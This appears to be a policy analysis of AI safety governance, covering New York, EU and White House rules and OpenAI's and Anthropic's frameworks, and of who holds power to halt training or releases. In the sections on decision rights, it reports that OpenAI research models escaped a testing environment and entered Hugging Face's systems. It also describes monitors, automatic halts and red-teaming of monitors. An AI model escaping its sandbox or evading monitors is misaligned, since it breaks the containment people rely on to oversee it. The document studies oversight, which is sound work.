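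New York's law will add little for safety staff, at least at first. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

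MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has neither third-party audits nor whistleblower protections. Both could have helped researchers. The act does keep a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies can meet that deadline only if somebody technical is available to work out what happened, which gives them a reason to keep engineers on call, though they don't have to fix the problem in that time. New York may require more later, because the act lets a new state office make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

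### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code covers in more detail how a company organises itself. Signing it is voluntary but is a recognised way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter deals with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the Act's duties for these models, by demanding information, inspecting models or ordering recalls.

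Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the clause that bears most directly on safety staff. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

- **Oversight** of the whole process, normally by a board committee or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by executives who run the activities that create them. The Code's examples are a Head of Research and a Head of Product.
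- **Support and monitoring**, which includes carrying out risk assessments, under an executive such as a Chief Risk Officer.
- **Assurance**, meaning a check for the board on whether the other arrangements are adequate, for instance by a head of internal audit.

Under the Code, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. A company that follows this division of responsibilities automatically meets the measure, but it could try to justify a different one. The division makes the people who assess a model more independent if they work for that executive, because their boss does not also have a product to launch. However, the executive with the product to launch owns the risk, while the independent executive supports and monitors. The independent executive could also be a lawyer or an accountant, since the Code describes the job but not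 the training it requires.

Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with responsibility for systemic risk, in amounts appropriate to the risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Under the Code, a team in that position could point to a written commitment, but it would have to argue about what "appropriate" means, because the Code sets no minimum and the Head of Product is also entitled to resources.

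A reporting duty makes the measure easier to enforce. For each model, the company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must describe the access and other resources that the company gave its internal evaluation teams. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company must supply more if the AI Office asks. An official could therefore notice that a company had halved the resources for a test, or that the test was poor. Neither state law has a comparable requirement.

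In the same report, the company must justify in detail why it considered the risks acceptable, give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. This covers decisions to develop a model as well as to sell it, so it applies earlier than SB 53's review before deployment. The company must also state whether outsiders, including independent evaluators, influenced the decision. No similar requirement covers objections from its own researchers, although a complete account of the decision ought to include them.

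The Code also asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its example indicators include letting staff challenge decisions, acting on internal reports, giving risk assessors enough independence to judge without bias, and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities. It also lists an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Researchers at a company that did all of this would have considerable standing. But these are only examples, and a company could cite the survey and leave out the rest.

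How much these requirements matter depends on who reads the reports. In July 2025, a year before enforcement was due to begin, the experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In their statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they praised the office's existing employees but described them as few and constantly working to urgent deadlines.

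### The White House Accord: researchers or controllers?

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

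The Accord has four layers. First, companies are to set up internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, they are to "empower an internal team" to ensure that those controls work and that any problems get fixed, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

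In September these commitments had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed some on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| The appointment of an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
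| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for having minimum standards in place to audit against. The board committee could meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due, but it may not have an audit by then because the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

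It isn't clear who will staff the internal teams. In the December statement, the companies promised to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Monitoring model safety sounds like a job for researchers, but under the Accord itself the team checks that the controls work, which is what internal auditors and financial controllers do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described the agreement as multiple layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

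The second layer is more naturally read as controllers, with the researchers in the first. The first layer includes measuring whether a model can help with a chemical attack or will break into systems it wasn't supposed to touch. The second layer checks that these measurements happen and that the alarms go to someone. It would still need some technical people, because the way to find out whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model is to try to get misbehaviour past it, as OpenAI's self-improvement safety researchers do. A team without anyone able to do this could confirm that the monitor was running but would learn little about whether it works.

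The Accord's fourth layer may be its most useful part for researchers. If the people who operate the controls report directly to a board committee, they can reach directors without going through the executives who want to launch. How much this helps depends largely on whether they speak to the committee or send a page that somebody else summarises.

The wording also became weaker, because in September the companies agreed to "empower" a team, and by December the deadline was for them to "form" one. A company with a safety department could probably meet that deadline by giving some existing staff a new team name. Who it appoints, who they report to and whether they can insist on repairs will be better evidence than an announcement on 31 December.

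### How OpenAI turned its duties into procedure

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It applies the relevant parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

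The general approach is the same. OpenAI tests a model for dangerous capabilities, compares the results with risk tiers, adds safeguards where necessary and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats have three tiers each. The top tier for cyber offence covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

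Under the one firm release rule in OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently. The rule does not name a decision-maker, and the statement that a model within acceptable levels "may be approved" does not specify who approves it. Whether a model has reached a tier is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI also records why it considers the risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding, which is almost exactly the record described in the EU Code. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group inform this record "as available and appropriate".

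The legal document contains a duty not to release an unacceptably risky model, but the decision rights are set out elsewhere, and OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on who decides. The legal document also contains little about training. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might evade human oversight.

OpenAI is much more specific about changes to the document. The Head of Preparedness, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel, the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Chief Information Security Officer and the executive leadership may all propose updates. Technical staff are well represented on that list, but the legal department determines which updates will keep the framework "state-of-the-art", which is partly a scientific question. Material changes go to the board's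 Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the EU Code, "for oversight".

Lawyers have good reason to manage the framework because it exists to satisfy laws, but managing it gives them a continuing role in safety procedure. Legal and compliance reviews check that OpenAI's risk management follows the framework. Researchers have no corresponding right to review a lawyer's opinion that a launch complies with it.

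OpenAI's framework leaves out parts of Commitment 8 of the EU Code. It gives oversight for EU purposes to OpenAI Ireland's board, but it doesn't name an executive who is responsible for the risks or one who monitors them independently of research and product. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to providing staff or computing power for safety researchers. OpenAI may well have covered these points in the full version that the Code requires, since this is only the public summary. Outsiders can't use the summary to check whether OpenAI's researchers have the independence and resources that the Code describes.

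### From the statute to the researcher

California requires AI companies to review risk assessments as part of deciding whether to deploy a model. Several people have to act on that requirement before it affects anyone's work. Suppose OpenAI is about to launch a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon.

1. **OpenAI writes the rule.** The statute requires a description of the company's approach, and OpenAI supplies one, with its tiers and its holistic judgment. This is the earliest point at which the duty can become paperwork. If the wording is loose enough, every launch will satisfy it.
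2. **A compliance officer turns the rule into a control.** The control might be a record showing that the biological assessment existed before launch and that a named executive reviewed it. Dates and signatures are easy to check. The quality of the test is much harder, especially for someone without a technical background, which was acceptable for the compliance post that Anthropic advertised in Dublin. A control that checks only for the document will produce the document.
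3. **A researcher does the assessment.** This takes a nearly finished model, computing power and time, and California guarantees none of them. If the launch date is already fixed, the researcher runs whatever tests fit. The resulting report is honest and complete as far as it goes, and may not go very far.
4. **The results reach the people who decide.** The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it. If they settled on the launch beforehand, they can still review the assessment, as the law requires, and change nothing.
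5. **OpenAI publishes a summary.** The researcher's main doubt can shrink to half a sentence here, or vanish. The company may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The third and fourth steps matter most to a researcher's standing, but California regulates them least. A compliance officer could carry out the second step correctly and never notice a failure at the fourth.

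The officer could also help a good deal. A control requiring that researchers get the final model at least two weeks before launch would be as easy to check as a signature, and would give them time they might otherwise have to ask for. Another could require the executive to answer the researcher's objections in writing. None of the four texts prevents a company from writing its controls this way, but whether it does will depend on whether anyone asks the researchers what they need.

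### When the law makes a company keep its word

There is a strong argument that SB 53 matters more than this suggests. A company that broke its own safety framework used to risk only some embarrassment, but now it is legally required to comply. California also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. CIO Dive puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

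This lets a researcher raise a legal objection to a launch. A vice president with a launch date can disagree with a researcher's opinion that a model is too dangerous, but the general counsel has to deal with a claim that the launch would violate the company's published framework. The researcher's formal authority hasn't changed, but they may gain effective authority, meaning that the company acts differently because of their findings. On this view, the new compliance staff are useful allies, since their job is to look for gaps between what the company promises in its framework and what it does.

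The researcher's notes also become more important. If California sued OpenAI for deploying a model whose risks exceeded acceptable levels, an internal memo warning of this would be among the best evidence. Executives who know this have a reason to take such a memo seriously, but also a reason to prefer that nobody writes one.

The argument works best where the promise is precise, but the law gives companies a reason to be vague. A prosecutor could use any number or deadline in a framework against the company, while a phrase like "holistic judgment" is hard to violate. Steptoe lists missing frameworks, disclosures and incident reports as examples of possible violations. These are much easier to prove than a bad decision about a dangerous model, particularly because California exempts statements about risk and compliance made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

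OpenAI's use of two documents may narrow the effect further. It designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under Californian law. The duty to comply would then apply to that document, but might not apply to the Preparedness Framework, which contains the practices that go beyond legal requirements and specifies who makes decisions. A court might hold that the reference to the appendix extends the duty to those rules. A broader ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also prevents OpenAI from lying about them. But a researcher who found a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone would have a weaker legal case than the argument assumes.

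A company can also rewrite its framework. California requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't stop it from weakening its commitments. The fine is small. Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 came to about $725,000 an hour, so $1 million would pay its staff for less than an hour and a half. A finding that a company had misled the public about safety would probably cost it more than the fine, especially if it was trying to sell shares at the time.

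The European Commission can also order a recall, which is a heavier sanction because the company would lose the release itself. That gives executives a better reason to listen to whoever can tell them, before launch, that the justification in the Model Report would fail inspection. Often that person will be a technical safety researcher, because a lawyer can check that the report contains a justification but needs the researcher's help to tell whether it is true.

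## Who may stop a training run or a release on paper

No law gives a safety researcher the power to stop a model, so any such power has to come from the companies' own rules. A simple way to read those rules is to imagine that one person objects to a model while everyone else wants to go ahead, and then look up what happens next. The possible answers form a scale of formal authority:

- **To be informed.** The person learns the test results or the decision. The model goes ahead whatever they think.
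- **To advise.** The decision-maker hears the person's view first and may then ignore it.
- **To block unless overruled.** The model waits until a named superior overrules the objection, so somebody senior has to take responsibility for going ahead.
- **To veto.** The model waits until the person has a change of mind, or until the company replaces the person.

A person may have a veto over training but no say over a release, or the reverse. This matters because a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A veto over public releases would not have applied to that model.

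### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's main rules are in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. They were still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied them to a new model and linked to the April 2025 revision. A release goes through five steps.

1. **Researchers test the model.** They run automated tests, for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
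2. **The Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous the model is.** The group weighs all the evidence as well as the scores, and can ask for a deeper study. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat.
3. **The group judges the safeguards.** A Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. It must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
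4. **Leadership decides.** Leadership means "the CEO or a person designated by them". This person makes "all final decisions", which include accepting any remaining risk.
5. **Directors can intervene.** The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises leadership, but leadership can decide without it. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions within the group.

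OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive has the final say on whether they do. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagrees, OpenAI could release the model and maintain that it had kept its promise.

The group has more power over questions that come before the launch decision. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to disaster. It also has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, which gives it some leverage even if it can't make the launch decision. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, it settles disagreements over whether to publish an incident, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

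Ordinary employees have a right to a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation if they ask, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who read that summary and then saw the model launch unchanged could work out that leadership had rejected the advice. Outsiders would find this harder. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments and keeping a record of the group's reasoning, but the framework doesn't specifically require it to disclose that leadership overruled the group or to answer the group's objections.

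The procedure also covers only some objections. The framework deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risks it tracks within that category are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so a researcher who thinks a new model is dangerously manipulative can still complain, but has to do so outside this procedure.

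### Training and internal use at OpenAI

The framework has different rules for different stages, a feature that *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on its first version, welcomed. In the current version, the stages look like this:

| Capability | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use (cybersecurity only) | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
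| Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | Safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans a release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

For each kind of Critical capability, the document's strictest rule commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard is easier than building one, although a separate rule also requires sufficient safeguards during development. The framework doesn't name anyone who can order the halt. Leadership makes all final decisions, so the power presumably belongs to the chief executive, and a researcher who believes a model has become Critical can only report it.

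On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model got that far. It had already paused some training in August, but it said it was taking "the time necessary" to meet its own standards, which reads more like a management decision than a rule being applied.

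OpenAI went further on 28 September with its guidelines on safety cases for training, which let the head of safety, among other senior leaders, veto a run. This is the strongest formal power OpenAI has publicly given to anyone whose main job is safety. The guidelines also give the colleague who writes the dissent against a safety case an unusual right to an answer. The Safety Advisory Group has no such right to an answer from leadership under the Preparedness Framework.

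The veto applies to frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and not to releases. It comes from what OpenAI called "initial guidelines". The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before such runs continue, but it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. It also isn't clear how the veto fits with the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive makes all final decisions. If the head of safety vetoed a run that the chief executive wanted to continue, the head of safety could cite the guidelines and the chief executive could cite the framework.

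In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The move to internal deployment deserves its own review because it takes the model out of its isolated environment and gives it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

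日本時事新聞's long summary of the document doesn't identify who conducts these reviews or who can fail a model. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. A compulsory review is better than an optional one, but "must pass a review" gives authority only to whoever decides whether the model passes. If the team that wants the model to advance makes that decision, the review is closer to a checklist.

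OpenAI can also stop a model through its Control Room, a central system for managing research jobs, which can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. The system also stops a job automatically and alerts the security staff if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The researchers who choose what triggers an automatic halt have real influence over training, without having to persuade a vice president each time. The same summary doesn't specify who can give the order by hand, or who can restart the job afterwards.

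### The directors who can overrule OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the best claim to a power over releases that the chief executive doesn't control. According to Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024 and gave it, "along with the full board", the authority "to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

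The Preparedness Framework, written seven months later, instead has the committee review decisions and request information, and gives the board the power to reverse decisions. Neither text settles what happens if the committee wants a delay and the rest of the board doesn't. The announcement was about model launches, so it offers no clear power over training, but the framework's wording, "a decision", is broad enough to include decisions about training.

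The committee had four members in 2024. Zico Kolter, the chair, is a computer science professor and an active AI researcher, though not at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer. They are well placed to ask awkward questions, but they need to know which ones to ask. Under the 2024 arrangement, the company's leadership briefs them on safety evaluations, and the published rules give researchers no right to raise an objection with the committee directly. The committee's veto is therefore weaker than it looks on paper, because its members hear mainly from the leadership they are supposed to check.

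### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic's equivalent document is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its change log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Before its latest rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards were adequate, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic set up the Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in it, to guard the company's public mission.

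A duty to approve is close to a veto, because a decision made without the required approval breaks the policy. On paper, this gave the officer much more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But the policy named the officer and the chief executive together, without specifying whose view would prevail if they disagreed. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was a scientist within management rather than a junior researcher challenging it.

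The earlier versions also committed Anthropic that, if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, it would hold back more powerful training until they caught up. But when Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, the policy allowed it to reduce the "interim risk to acceptable levels" by other means.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The argument for dropping it is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful developers will build the same dangerous models. In place of the commitment, Anthropic publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI,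 explains that the Risk Reports also give the company's reasons for continuing. Anthropic can use them to warn that the industry as a whole is running an unacceptable risk and still proceed.

Researchers lost formal leverage under the new policy. The old one obliged the company to hold back if a researcher showed that a model had become too capable for its safeguards. Now a researcher with the same finding can only advise the company, through a report that has to persuade someone. It may well do so, and a published report is harder to ignore than an internal memo.

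In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free, as any company is, to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". The change log has no definition of "we", and the Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't appear in its notes on the 2026 versions. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) wrote in the announcement, an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and since February Anthropic's own policy has relied mostly on the company being willing.

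### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust gained power in 2026, while the commitment to pause ended. According to GovAI, both the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk (the danger the model adds to what competitors' models already pose). This requirement counts as a veto on the scale. It covers the case where a company is most likely to fool itself, since "they would do it anyway" can justify nearly anything. It doesn't cover a decision that rests on the claim that a model is simply safe.

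Version 3.2, from the end of April, also lets the Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. The approval power is useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can usually find sympathetic ones. The Trust also has something of a public platform in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

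The Trust's larger power is indirect. It can elect most of Anthropic's board, which can replace the chief executive. This is a serious threat, but it is poorly suited to delaying a launch by two weeks, because the Trust would be using a vote on who runs the company to settle a dispute about one model. Ordinary shareholders have even less influence over launches, because they vote on directors and corporate changes.

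When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it included a provision that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar provision applies after the listing, the way votes are spread across the five classes of stock in Anthropic's prospectus will determine how secure the trustees' powers are. Trustees do not have a full veto if they expect investors to rewrite the rules after an unpopular decision.

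### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers are vaguer about who may stop a training run or a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. The companies mostly said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

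Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, allows the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after a corporate governance body has found its safety case adequate. That body can therefore block a release, but Google does not specify which of its internal councils will fill this role. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model at its "critical" level of risk and not to release one at its "high" level, but gave no individual researcher the power to invoke that promise. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", employees with responsibility for particular dangers. xAI also undertook to shut down a system temporarily if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely, but the framework again used only "we" for whoever would make that judgement.

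### Who holds the powers

| Body | Who its members are | Strongest published power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Company leaders from several departments | To advise on releases |
| Reviewers of training safety cases, OpenAI | Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist | To veto a training run, under guidelines |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Directors, with an AI professor in the chair in 2024 | To delay a release, along with the full board |
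| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | A co-founder and scientist, from October 2024 | To approve training and releases, before the 2026 rewrite |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Outsiders with no financial stake | To refuse approval where the case rests on marginal risk |

None of these bodies reserves a seat for a working safety researcher. Researchers write the reports, run the tests and, at OpenAI, draft the dissents, but the people who can stop a training run or a release are executives, directors or trustees. Several of them used to do research or still do, which probably helps them understand a warning, but their authority comes with their senior posts.

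Lawyers and compliance staff don't hold much power to stop a training run or release either. A lawyer may sit on the Safety Advisory Group, since its members come from across the company, and one sat on the board committee. OpenAI's legal department controls updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, but that authority covers only the document. Growth in legal and policy hiring hasn't given lawyers the authority that researchers might have expected to have themselves. The power to stop a model has stayed mostly with company leaders.

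Those people also have a large say in changing the rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and sends leadership a recommendation, as it does on other matters. In a small example from Anthropic's change log, the company admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Its explanation, that short deadlines led to rushed and worse tests, is reasonable, but a researcher can't rely much on a deadline that the company can double after missing it.

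Even a fixed rule depends on someone judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, and who makes that judgement matters more when it is more subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Should the head of safety have a veto?

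The simplest argument for a veto is that the person who makes the final decision has a conflict of interest. A chief executive is responsible for revenue, meeting investors' expectations and keeping up with competitors, but also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even a well-meaning executive can make the wrong decision when the danger is a researcher's estimate and the benefits of launching are certain and arrive this quarter.

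A veto would also change behaviour well before anyone used it, and might matter a lot even if nobody ever did. Suppose a product team plans a launch for June. If the head of safety can only advise, the easiest approach is to finish the product, collect the advice in May and hope it isn't too bad. If the head of safety can stop the launch, the team has good reason to ask in February which tests the model will have to pass. The researchers then get an early version of the model and time to work on it, which the laws discussed earlier don't guarantee them.

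The best argument against giving the head of safety a veto is that it changes who gets the job. Suppose a chief executive is choosing between two candidates, one who would object to four launches out of twenty and one who would object to only one. If the post is advisory, hiring the more critical candidate means three more uncomfortable meetings, and the chief executive may well accept those for the sake of good advice. If the post carries a veto, it means three more delayed launches, and the less critical candidate now seems to the chief executive to have much better judgement. The company may then hear fewer objections than before, even though the post has more power, while telling the public that the head of safety approved every release.

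A chief executive could weaken a safety veto by giving it to someone agreeable, but this is mostly a problem with letting the chief executive appoint the head of safety. The same problem exists with advisers, to a lesser degree, since OpenAI's leadership already chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decline to reappoint them after a year. If only the board committee or the Trust could appoint or dismiss the head of safety, the chief executive couldn't choose someone agreeable. Giving several people a veto, as in OpenAI's guidelines for training, also helps a little, because all of them would have to be agreeable. It helps less if they all report to the same boss.

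A second objection remains even with better appointments. A head of safety with an absolute veto can be wrong, and will get more blame for one disaster than for ten unnecessary delays. Delays also do harm, especially when the new model has better safeguards than the one customers are already using.

For releases, the power to block unless overruled looks like the better option. An objection from the head of safety would stop the launch, and only the chief executive could restart it, by answering in writing. The directors would receive copies of the objection and the answer before the model was released, so the chief executive would still make the final decision but could not make it without their knowledge. OpenAI could adopt this with modest changes to the Preparedness Framework, since the Safety Advisory Group already writes down its reasoning and the committee can already ask to see it.

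The case for letting a safety researcher stop first and argue afterwards is much stronger for a training run than for a release. A run that has started to go wrong may do damage while people discuss it, and a mistaken halt usually only wastes computing time. OpenAI has built a switch for stopping runs and should also publish a list of who is allowed to use it.

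## What happened when safety staff objected or a model was held back

Written powers can sit unused for years, and people with no powers at all sometimes get a launch moved by being persuasive in a meeting. To find out how much weight safety researchers carry, it helps to look at what companies did when somebody objected, or when a model seemed too dangerous. About a dozen such cases at OpenAI and Anthropic have become public since 2023. Five questions make them easier to compare:

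1. **Who raised the concern?** A delay that a researcher asked for is evidence about researchers. A delay that the Commerce Department asked for isn't.
2. **Who decided?** If the objector and the decision-maker are different people, the objector had to persuade someone.
3. **What prompted the decision?** This may not be the concern. Suppose a researcher warns in March that the test environments are insecure and the company carries on. In July a model gets out, and the company stops training. The researcher was right, but the escape stopped the training.
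4. **What changed?** A model may come out later, a team may get more computing power, or the company may publish a blog post.
5. **Did anyone involved cite a law?** A general counsel can win an argument with a statute in a private meeting, so a "no" here is much weaker evidence than a "yes".

Researchers had effective authority in a case if one of them raised the concern, the company acted because of it, and something changed. Few public cases include enough detail to check all three conditions.

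### The 20% promise

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, and in May 2024 it closed the team. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left and said OpenAI had not kept the promise. Fortune's report is consistent with his account.

Later that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The percentage was the same, but the promise no longer named a team. Leike could check the original promise by looking at what his team received, whereas checking the later one would require seeing the whole company's computing use and deciding what counts as safety. A filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to make a bomb is useful and would surely count, but it doesn't give researchers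 computing power for their experiments.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models during research added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That is a substantial increase, but it is measured against one part of OpenAI's computing, not the total. Any comparison with the 20% promised in 2023 therefore has to account for what each figure is a percentage of.

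In this case researchers raised the concern, and OpenAI's management made the decision. Nobody has publicly explained why the team didn't get the promised computing power. No AI law then in force covered a safety team's resources, so the researchers had no legal requirement to cite. This is the clearest defeat for researchers on the public record, because they lost despite a public promise that gave a specific figure.

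### Two delays that came out in court

The best evidence that someone can delay an OpenAI release is Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by staff at two advocacy groups, quotes him as recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter said the committee also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He testified that nobody had pushed back.

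The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones because there were more of them. A request for data delays the launch until someone finds the answer, without a veto and without any executive having to overrule anyone or admit to having been overruled.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's leaders may readily accept the committee's judgement, the delays may have been short, or the launches may have been running late anyway. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and as of September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The other committee members were therefore asking for delays from a company they helped to direct, which may also explain why the company did not object.

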